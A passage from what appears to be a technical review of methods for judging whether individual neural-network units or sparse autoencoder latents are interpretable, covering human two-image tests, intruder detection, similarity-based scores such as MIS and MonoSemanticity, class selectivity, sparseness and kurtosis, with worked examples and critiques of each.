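a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀d₁₀

Each d is a pattern made from a mixture of neurons, as in a sparse autoencoder, and each z is the amount of that pattern in the image. The method, non-negative matrix factorization, doesn't allow negative numbers in d or z. The experiment compared the neuron with whichever of its ten patterns was strongest most often on the 300 images.

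The researchers also fixed a flaw in the task. If a unit's strongest images all show monkeys and its weakest show furniture, a participant can pick the monkey image without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, faces or trees. In the second and third experiments, the weak reference images therefore came from the same categories as the strong ones, or from the nearest broader category that had enough images. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully.

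| Network | Weak references | Neurons | Dictionary patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The first neuron figure is close to the 83% from the 2023 study, so the basic result replicates. People did better with the dictionary patterns in all three experiments. Accuracy with these patterns was higher in deeper layers, but there was no significant trend for neurons.

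The advantage of four to nine points is real but modest, and the comparison somewhat favours the dictionary. The researchers could choose the most prominent of ten patterns but could not choose neurons in the same way. They learned each dictionary from images that strongly activated one neuron, so the experiment doesn't test a dictionary for a whole layer, which is what most SAE research uses. After looking through the trials, they thought that matching categories had only partly removed the shortcut. All three experiments concern strong activations, as does the easy version of the 2023 test.

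The most interesting result is the comparison between networks. With neurons, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally interpretable. With dictionary patterns, ResNet-50 was better. Colin and colleagues attribute this to more superposition in ResNet-50, and measured how close each pattern d is to a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − Σd / √(Σd²)) / (√p − 1)

This score is 1 if the pattern consists of a single neuron and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. In a layer of four neurons, a pattern spread equally over two neurons scores 0.59. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, a small difference in the expected direction.

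This complicates the 2023 result, because if larger networks spread features over more neurons, their features could have become easier to understand without any change in their neurons' scores. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes each feature has its own unit. Training also seems to affect interpretability in ways that size does not. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (2026) finds that a version of the image transformer DINO adjusted to match people's judgements of which images are similar was significantly more interpretable than both the original and a newer version.

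### The retrained InceptionV1

In October 2026, Cammarata reported that 99% to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer became easily interpretable when the network was retrained with ordinary architectural improvements, which researchers had introduced later to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same. The original network had almost no easily interpretable neurons in that layer, which had helped persuade researchers that neurons were the wrong unit of study. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Cammarata therefore attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers to learning problems in the old architecture, made worse by weak tools, rather than to superposition.

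The finding about size fits the 2023 study, which also found that scale makes little difference. The finding about architecture fits less well, since ConvNeXt and ViT are much more modern than GoogLeNet and people understood their units no better. This may be because the 2023 study also sampled normalization layers and the outputs of blocks with skip connections (which add a block's input to its output). Such units are more like the residual-stream coordinates in the BERT study than like neurons. Cammarata may also have made changes to the network that ConvNeXt and ViT lack.

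The larger difference is in the evidence, because the 99% to 100% figure comes from one researcher's inspection, in what Cammarata calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues followed it with more formal tests, but on language models. An inspector who knows which network a neuron comes from, and expects it to be interpretable, may accept a looser theme than a sceptic would.

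Someone who has spent months inspecting a network can look at a neuron's weak activations, follow it through training, and say what it detects, which a participant in a two-image trial cannot do. Cammarata has also published the network so that others can browse it and check the neurons themselves.

Inspection and psychophysics tests give conflicting evidence about the original InceptionV1. Researchers who inspected its last layer found it almost hopeless to interpret. Yet Borowski and colleagues included its late layers in their tests, and accuracy was reasonably high in most layers. The easy version of the two-image task would therefore be a poor way to check Cammarata's result, because it might give both networks good scores.

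A better check would mix random last-layer neurons from the original and retrained networks and hide which came from which. Weak references from matching categories would be especially important, because a classifier's last layers are likely to follow its classes closely. The references should come from several parts of the activation range, and the queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. If Cammarata is right, accuracy should fall much less for the retrained network. The check would still need a separate judgement of whether each neuron's examples belong together, because a neuron with several clear meanings could pass.

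Even a good result would apply only to an image classifier. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models, and that the researcher's post gives the public an unrealistic picture.

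## Testing whether a unit's examples belong together

A neuron with several clear meanings can pass the two-image task, so detecting it requires testing whether its activating inputs resemble one another. Neither test needs a written description, so both suit units whose meaning is hard to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell its activating examples from others.

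### Spotting the intruder

Their main test, *intruder detection*, has four steps for each SAE latent:

1. Divide the latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength (deciles) and pick one at random.
2. Take four passages of 32 tokens from that decile and mark the activating tokens.
3. Add a fifth passage, the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. Mark random tokens in it, about as many as in the other four.
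4. Ask a judge which passage is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and served as the human judges. Over 56 latents they found the intruder 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing, and 78% of the time in the strongest deciles. A third of the latents scored over 80% and one in seven scored below 30%. Each latent had only 10 to 20 trials, so a typical latent's score has a standard error of about 12 points.

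The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. People usually scored higher than the model, which Paulo and Belrose take as a reassuring sign that it wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Language models are much stronger now, so anyone who uses a newer one as the judge should repeat the comparison with people. A judge can also be too weak for the task, as with Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27% of the time.

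Intruder detection is much harder on polysemantic units than the two-image task is. Suppose a unit has two unrelated meanings, equally common in every decile. Half the time, three of the four passages share a meaning and the fourth has the other, so the judge has to guess between the fourth passage and the intruder. Otherwise the intruder is the only passage without a partner, and the judge finds it. That gives an accuracy of 75%. The table extends the calculation, for a judge who notices every match and makes no mistakes:

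| Unrelated meanings, equally common | Intruder detection | Two-image task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 93% |
| 10 | 29% | 81% |

Like the detection test for descriptions, this test doesn't show whether a unit stays inactive on near misses, because the intruder is usually about something unrelated.

It also misses a unit whose meaning changes with activation strength, because all four activating passages come from one decile. To look for this, Paulo and Belrose ran a variant where all five passages activate the same latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile. If a latent is monosemantic and simply on or off, passages from different deciles should look alike and accuracy should be about 20%. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 51% when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. Paulo and Belrose conclude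 that most latents can't be both binary and monosemantic.

Most latents don't behave as if they measure the intensity of a single feature. If they did, a strong example among weak ones should be as easy to spot as a weak one among strong ones. But when the four passages came from a low decile, the judge never beat guessing, and it scored about 13% when the intruder came from a high decile. Perhaps weak examples vary so much that one of them often looks odder than the strong example. This variant of the test can't show whether the weak examples contain a different concept or a fainter version of the same one.

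### Replacing the judge with a similarity model

Asking a person or a large language model about every unit is slow. A faster approach uses a smaller model to turn each input into an embedding, then measures how alike two inputs are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

For text, Paulo and Belrose tried *example embedding scoring*. They took one new passage that activates the latent and one that doesn't, and calculated for each:

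Δ = (average similarity to examples of its own kind) − (average similarity to examples of the other kind)

A latent scores well if Δ tends to be positive. The method is fast, but over the 56 latents its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for a language model doing the intruder task. With so few latents, the true value of the 0.48 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.66. The embedding model had only 22 million parameters, and it represented each passage as a whole, with no information about what the marks around the activating tokens meant. A latent that fires on one word in many different contexts will therefore look incoherent.

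Similarity models have worked better for images. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, defined an *interpretability index*, which is the average similarity between a unit's top five images:

II = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over pairs of the top five images

They tried three versions of sim, based on average colour, on whether the images have the same class label, and on LPIPS, which compares the images' activations inside an image classifier. To check LPIPS against people, they used it to do the two-image task, choosing the query most similar to any one of the nine references. Its choices matched people's reasonably well only in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement). This check tests the similarity measure, not the index, which doesn't use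 the two-image task.

Klindt and colleagues found that k-means directions had a higher index than neurons in an early layer. K-means groups images with similar activations, so a direction through the middle of a group will tend to have similar top images whether or not the network uses it. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected a similar effect in BERT.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-image task more successfully. Let q₊ and q₋ be the strongly and weakly activating query images, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a query to the reference images E. For each query, they calculated how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

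Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ( α × (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) ), with σ as in Net2Vec

The *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS) is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries. The constant α sets how strongly p depends on the difference between the two Δs. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had rated in the 2023 study of nine networks. Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.3 and 0.4. The Δs are then 0.3 and −0.1, a difference of 0.4, so p is 0.92 when α is 6.

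Across the 767 units from that study, MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Since each human score comes from only about 30 answers, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. In a further test, the researchers used MIS to pick the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring unrated units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the first group much easier than the second. This is the best validation of any score in this section, but it depends heavily on the similarity model:

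| Similarity model | Correlation with human scores, per unit |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.70 |
| DreamSim, which its makers tuned on human judgements of likeness | 0.80 |

All three ranked whole networks almost equally well, so a good ranking of networks doesn't show that a measure is reliable for single units.

Researchers used MIS to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). In a ResNet-50, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks learn simple features such as colours first and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to understand.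 But visually uniform features are the easiest for a similarity model to match, so part of the decline might be an artifact of the measure.

Because MIS approximates human performance on the easy version of the task, it has the same weakness at lower activations. The researchers also warn that optimizing a network for MIS could produce high scores without making the network's workings clearer.

### Using every image

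MIS and the interpretability index use only the images at the extremes of a unit's range. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted to avoid choosing a fixed number of top images, because some units are much more specialised than others. Their *MonoSemanticity score* (MS) covers all pairs of images and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

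MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

ã is the unit's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but its description and its scores of up to 1.00 fit this weighted average. Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two images have a similarity of 0.8, and each of the other two pairs has a similarity of 0.1. The weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, so MS is 0.415/0.65 = 0.64, compared with an unweighted average of 0.33.

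To validate MS, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about pairs of units, and each question received three answers. Participants saw the top 16 images for each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer agreed with MS 79% of the time, and agreement ranged from 56% when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other to over 90% when they were far apart. However, participants were asked about similarity, so the study mainly shows that the embeddings measure similarity as people do.

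For the image model CLIP, the best latent in each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the original units scored 0.01. This gap is poor evidence of a huge improvement because the score for the original units is almost uninformative. They averaged 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, which would be hard to explain if the score reflected differences in meaning.

The rescaling is the likely cause. The original units are coordinates of the residual stream, as in the BERT study, and are active to some degree on nearly every image. Suppose such a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 parrot photographs and 0.5 on the other 49,950 images. Pairs of parrots make up about 0.0004% of the total weight, so MS is almost exactly the average similarity of all images. An SAE latent with an activation of 1 on the same 50 photographs and 0 elsewhere would get the average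 similarity of the parrot photographs. The score therefore depends on how sparsely a unit activates as well as how coherent its examples are, and it doesn't account for units that have a separate meaning at each end of their activation range.

With a different embedding model, CLIP, the original units scored 0.48 instead of 0.01, and the average for SAE latents rose to between 0.52 and 0.63. Very high scores can also be misleading, since a latent that activates on only two nearly identical images would score close to 1.

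SAEs improved interpretability less when measured by MIS. In one layer of GoogLeNet, MIS was about 0.91 for both the original units and the SAE latents. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, it rose from 0.85 for the original units to as much as 0.92 for the latents.

### Likeness without an outside model

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace the problem with MS to the geometry of embeddings. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, so CLIP inflates every score. Their *Tversky Monosemanticity Score* (TMS) uses the SAE itself to judge likeness. It treats an image as the set B of latents that are more active than their average in training, and compares two images by

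similarity = (latents in both sets) / (latents in both sets + latents in only one)

The TMS of a latent is the average similarity of up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of the five latents, so their similarity is 0.6. The idea is that a latent for one concept will tend to activate alongside the same other latents.

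A latent for the colour red, however, could be perfectly monosemantic and still appear with fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets. Sparser SAEs also have an advantage in TMS, because two images that activate the same latent share at least that one. If each image has 10 active latents, their similarity is at least 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents, the minimum is 1/127, or 0.008. This may partly explain why the sparsest SAEs of one type had the highest TMS.

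The correlation between TMS and MS for individual latents ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 across 54 SAEs. It was usually above 0.75 for SAEs trained on DINOv3 and varied much more for CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński also removed the latents most relevant to an image class and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. On CLIP, accuracy fell more for SAEs with a higher TMS, and TMS predicted the drop better than MS when up to eight latents were removed. On DINOv3, MS predicted it better. Sparsity could explain much of this link between the scores and accuracy too, because sparse SAEs tend to concentrate information about a class in few latents. The study had no human judges, so it is unclear whether people would find high-scoring latents more coherent.

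### Scores that use concept labels

Labels offer another way to decide which examples belong together. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, train decision trees, which classify texts by a series of yes-or-no questions about units' activations, to detect a labelled concept. Their *Feature Monosemanticity Score* (FMS) combines three quantities:

- *Capacity*, A₀, is the accuracy of the best single unit.
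- *Local disentanglement* is 2 × (A₀ − A₁), where A₁ is the accuracy of the best unit that remains after removing the first.
- *Global disentanglement* is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more units to the best one.

FMS = A₀ × (local + global) / 2

For one SAE trained on Llama 3, the three values were 0.75, 0.10 and 0.79, giving an FMS of 0.34. This is close to the 0.25 that an SAE with no information about the concept would score, since its accuracies would all be 0.5, its local disentanglement 0 and its global disentanglement 1.

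FMS measures whether a single unit captures a concept, not whether the unit responds only to that concept. If an SAE has two identical latents that both detect a concept perfectly, removing one doesn't affect how well the concept can be detected, so FMS is 0.5 instead of 1, although both latents are still monosemantic. A unit that also responds to ten other things can score 1 if none of them appears in the labelled texts.

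In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) use labels differently, to measure how distinct a unit's activations are for different concepts. SAE latents scored higher than the original units on all five datasets tested. But a unit that always activated at 1 for sport, 2 for business and 3 for science would separate the three concepts perfectly while responding to all of them.

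### When the examples don't look alike

Every similarity score assumes some notion of likeness, which a unit for an abstract concept may not fit. The Halle Berry neuron would score poorly on similarity of colour or visual structure, because it responded to her written name as well as to pictures of her. The "John" neuron in Llama would probably score poorly on intruder detection, because its examples include passages about password cracking and the fourth Gospel, which have little in common. Showing the judge the words that follow the marked token might help, but only for neurons whose effect appears in the very next words.

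The opposite error is also possible. Filus and Pokuciński show a DINOv3 latent whose top images mix animals, textures, boats and food. Its MS was about 0.3, slightly higher than that of a latent for islands and musical instruments.

According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, some common criteria give only inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and only two define it. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, the "John" neuron could be monosemantic even if its examples don't resemble one another at all, and showing this would require changing its activation and observing the result.

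## Class selectivity, sparseness and kurtosis

Intervening on every unit is slow, and similarity scores require a judge or an outside model to decide which examples are alike. Some older statistics require only a unit's activations and, in some cases, the dataset's class labels. They take very little computation, even for a whole network, so researchers have often used them to find units that seem to represent something.

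### The class selectivity index

Neuroscientists often describe a brain cell by comparing its response to the stimulus it prefers with its response to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the idea for image classifiers. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class, and calculated

selectivity = (F − R) / (F + R)

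F is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and R is its average activation for all the other classes together. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes, and a unit's average activation is 1.0 for tigers, 0.9 for teapots and 0 for everything else. Then R is 0.9/999, or about 0.0009, and the index is 0.998. The unit responds strongly to two unrelated classes but gets a nearly perfect score, because the index averages the teapot activation with 998 zeros. A unit that responds equally to ten unrelated classes scores 0.98, and one that responds equally to 100 scores 0.82. If the dataset had only ten classes, the tiger and teapot unit would also score 0.82, so the index isn't comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes.

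A unit can score almost as high on the class selectivity index for its second favourite class as for its favourite. Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet that scored 0.813 for maypoles, its favourite class, and 0.808 for chainsaws, its second favourite. The average unit in the same layer scored 0.848 for its favourite class and 0.831 for its second favourite.

Gale and colleagues also constructed two artificial cases in which the index is badly misleading. A unit that activates on only one photograph scores 1, because R is 0. A unit whose activation is always slightly higher for one class than for the others can score very low, even though the images that activate it most all come from that class. If its average activation is 0.9 for that class and 0.8 for the rest, the index is only 0.06.

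Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low class selectivity score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about all the classes. The two measures can change in opposite directions, as when batch normalization lowered the selectivity of a network's units but raised their mutual information.

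The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. If F is 1 and R is −0.5, the index is 3, although it should never exceed 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) avoids this problem by calculating the index after ReLU. It built the index into training to test whether networks need selective units. The gated neurons of current language models can have negative activations, so they would need separate indices for positive and negative activations.

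*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines a different measure that is also called the class selectivity index. It uses only the class labels of the images that activate a unit most, and gives more weight to images that activate it more strongly. The index is 1 if all these images have the same label and 0 if they all have different labels.

### Butterfly detectors

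Gale and colleagues applied several measures of selectivity to the same 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly. One unit appeared to respond to Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Favourite class against the rest | 0.92 |
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that are from one class | 0.98 |
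| Maximum informedness | Share of the class above a threshold, minus the share of other images above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that ranks above every image from other classes | 0.08 or less |
| Localist separation | Whether *every* image of the class ranks above every other image | No |

This unit counts as a Monarch detector by the earlier standard, which requires 75% of the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly to show the same object. Of its top 60 images, 59 are Monarchs. But those are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the dataset, and another 72 Monarch images didn't activate the unit at all.

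A lower threshold catches most of the Monarch butterflies but lets in far more of the other images. Monarchs are only 0.17% of the images, and about 99% of the images above the threshold with the best informedness are not Monarchs. Informedness doesn't reflect this because it is a rescaled balanced accuracy (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1), so it makes detectors of rare classes look better than they are, as with the airplane unit in VGG-16.

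The measures also gave different results across the network. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers met the localist standard. The index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with informedness. For the hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from its preferred class.

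Network Dissection also ranked units differently than precision did. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus detector with the highest IoU (0.11) had no buses among its top 100 images, while another with an IoU of 0.08 had 58.

In another experiment, people looked at 100 synthetic images generated to activate a unit and said whether the images shared a recognisable object. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. For hidden units, the name people agreed on rarely matched the unit's favourite class. Everyone saw dogs in one unit's images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its favourite class according to the index was "monitor".

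Gale and colleagues conclude that precision and the class selectivity index give misleadingly high estimates, and that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. The first conclusion seems right, but the second depends on how strictly one defines "detector", as they acknowledge. The localist standard can be met, since small recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words have developed units that respond to only one letter. But an AlexNet unit that met it would have solved part of the classification problem by itself, before the output layer.

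A unit can also fail to detect a class without being polysemantic. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were, for example, black lines on orange, the unit could have one meaning and still fail every test in the table that requires it to find all the Monarchs and nothing else.

### Sparseness

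Sparseness statistics don't use class labels at all. The best-known one comes from theoretical work by Treves and Rolls on how many memories a network of brain cells can store. If r is a cell's firing rate for each stimulus, then

a = (average of r)² / (average of r²)

For a cell that fires 50 times a second for 20 of 100 pictures and not at all for the rest, the average rate is 10 and the average squared rate is 500, so a is 100/500 = 0.2. For an on-or-off cell like this one, a is simply the share of stimuli to which it responds. A *low* value therefore means a sparse response, which is confusing, and later researchers often use a version rescaled by Vinje and Gallant:

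S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of stimuli. S is 0 if the cell responds equally to all of them and 1 if it responds to only one.

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, calculated the sparseness measure *a* for neurons in macaque monkeys, using 23 pictures of faces and 45 of other things. They chose cells that responded more than twice as strongly to their best face as to their best non-face. The average value of *a* was 0.65, which is not sparse. When they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate, the average fell to 0.33, so the result depends heavily on what counts as zero. The cells clearly favored faces despite the high value of *a*, so a neuron doesn't have to be sparse to be understandable.

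These figures describe *lifetime sparseness*, or how rarely one unit responds over many inputs. *Population sparseness* uses the same formulas to describe how few units respond to one input. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) point out that earlier work often treated the two as interchangeable, but they can differ completely. If the same 1% of a layer's units fire equally strongly on every input, the layer's population sparseness is very high, but the lifetime sparseness of each active unit is zero. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, similarly found that different pictures activated much the same cells in every monkey dataset they examined.

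### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from rare, extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (a − ā)⁴ / (average of (a − ā)²)²

Here a is the unit's activation and ā is its average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some researchers subtract 3 and report the "excess". For a unit that is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, the formula simplifies to

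kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

Kurtosis and lifetime sparseness measure how rarely a unit fires, but not whether the inputs that activate it have anything in common. If a unit is either on or off, and is on for 1% of inputs, its kurtosis is about 98. Both statistics are the same whether that 1% is all text about chess or ten unrelated subjects at 0.1% each. Shuffling a unit's activations at random among the inputs would destroy any meaning it had without changing either statistic.

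A unit that perfectly detects a common concept will also score badly. If a concept is present on half of all tokens, a unit that fires on exactly those tokens has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers, because it raises each activation's deviation from the mean to the fourth power. Suppose the unit in the example above is tested on a million inputs. Adding one input with an activation of 100 raises its kurtosis from 98 to about 250,000. Two researchers who use different samples of the same text could therefore report very different values for the same unit, depending on whether their probe dataset includes that input.

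Negative activations cause problems here too, so each pole needs its own calculation. Take a neuron that is +1 on half of all tokens and −1 on the other half. Its average is 0, so Treves and Rolls's a is 0, which would make it perfectly sparse even though it is never inactive. Its kurtosis is 1, the least sparse value possible. Measurements of brain cells may need similar care. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* measures lifetime sparseness by *skewness*, which is positive when a distribution's extreme values are mostly on the high side. A neuron with equally informative extremes at both ends would have a skewness of about zero.

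### Sparseness and human understanding

It is still possible that rare firing goes along with interpretability in practice. A unit that fires on few images might respond to something specific, which people would find easier to spot. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this on the 767 image-network units that people had judged in the two-image task. They measured sparseness in two ways:

- the average share of positions in the unit's activation grid that were zero or negative;
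- the share of images on which the whole grid was zero or negative.

They compared each measure with human accuracy, separately for each of the nine networks, and found no meaningful relationship for either. They also tried local contrast, on the theory that people would more easily notice a feature that activates one small spot than one that activates a whole image. The rank correlations were between −0.24 and 0.14.

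With about 84 units per network and 30 answers per unit, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. It didn't test kurtosis. The bigger limitation is that polysemantic units can also do well on the two-image task. So the result shows that rare firing doesn't help people recognise a unit's strongest images, but not whether rarely firing units tend to have fewer meanings.

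### Universal neurons and dense latents

The most encouraging evidence for kurtosis comes from language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that appear in every copy of a model, on the theory that such neurons are more likely to be interpretable. They used five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they:

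1. recorded its activations on 100 million tokens;
2. found the neuron in each of the other four versions whose activations had the highest correlation with its own;
3. did the same with random mixtures of the other versions' neurons, as a baseline;
4. averaged the difference between the two correlations, and called the neuron *universal* if this was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

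The universal neurons' weighted sums, before the activation function, were usually negative and occasionally very positive, so they had higher skewness and kurtosis than those of other neurons in the same layer. The other neurons typically had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as in a normal distribution.

Universal neurons also usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a single word, some to the previous token (for instance, whether it contained a comma), and others to grammatical features or topics. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron fired most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens beginning with it.

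To sort the neurons, the researchers ran several hundred automatic tests, each with a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit". The score was the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the label removes:

score = 1 − (average variance within the "yes" and "no" groups, weighted by their size) / (total variance)

This score can distinguish units that have the same kurtosis. Of the two units with a kurtosis of 98, the one that fires only on chess scores 1 for the label "chess". The one that fires on ten unrelated subjects scores only about 0.1 for the best label for any one of them. The drawback is that someone has to think of the label first.

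Kurtosis may be a reasonable way to choose which neurons to look at first. But the researchers selected universal neurons and then found that they tend to have high kurtosis, which doesn't show that most neurons with high kurtosis are universal or interpretable. Testing whether they are interpretable would require ranking neurons by kurtosis and having people judge a sample from each part of the ranking, without knowing which part each neuron came from.

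Even the universal neurons may not be monosemantic. Many had near-duplicates within the same model, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the duplicates share a common feature but also respond to different rare ones. The correlation between two neurons depends mostly on the common feature, so it could be high even if their rare features differ.

Later results give reasons not to discard units with low kurtosis. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports an average skewness close to 0 for GPT-2's neurons and a kurtosis of 3.7 on film reviews and 3.9 on encyclopaedia entries, with similar results for a Llama model. These values are close to those of a normal distribution, as for the non-universal neurons above. But the paper also describes a neuron's range of activations for each class of text, and these ranges could carry information that a single statistic for the whole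 distribution would miss.

SAE latents pose a similar problem. Training pushes them to be rarely active, yet a substantial share fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. If such a latent were either on or off, its kurtosis would be between 1 and about 8. These *dense* latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and researchers have wondered whether they are a by-product of training the SAE. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested this by removing the part of the model's activations that the dense latents represent and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, so they seem to reflect something in the model itself, which a screen based on rare firing would miss.

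### Testing whether a layer's axes are special

Kurtosis can also help test whether a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its individual coordinates differ from arbitrary directions. One might want to know this before interpreting the coordinates one by one. MLP neurons form a privileged basis by design, because the activation function treats each neuron separately. The residual stream should not have one, because every component reads from it and writes to it through weights. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

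*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) proposes a test that calculates the kurtosis across all residual stream coordinates for each token, then averages it over many tokens. This is a form of population sparseness, since it compares many units on one input at a time.

The expected kurtosis without a privileged basis is 3. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution. A token's activations are a sum of such directions, and a sum of normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed.

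In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

To find the cause, they first changed the normalization step that treats coordinates slightly differently, which had no effect. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3, so the special axes were not necessary for good performance. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, because it scales each weight's update separately. A follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,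 also attributes the special axes to Adam.

High kurtosis is therefore good evidence that a layer's axes are special, but they can be special for reasons unrelated to concepts. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out meaningful axes, because their features could be normally distributed.

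## Comparing scores with random directions and untrained networks

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah could interpret the kurtosis of a residual stream because they knew that arbitrary axes would give a value of 3. Most scores for individual units have no such reference point. If a judge predicts a unit's behaviour from its description with 90% accuracy, but reaches 88% for arbitrary directions in the same layer, we learn almost nothing from the score about that unit in particular.

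Arbitrary directions can score well because inputs that are close together in activation space tend to be alike. The inputs furthest along almost any direction may therefore share a theme, as Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected in BERT.

### Three baselines

Researchers compare units with three kinds of baseline:

| Baseline | What it replaces | What a unit shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | The unit's activating inputs, with randomly chosen ones | The judge isn't just seeing a pattern that any set of inputs would suggest |
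| Random directions | The unit, with an arbitrary mixture of the units in its layer | The pattern isn't one that almost any direction in the layer would show |
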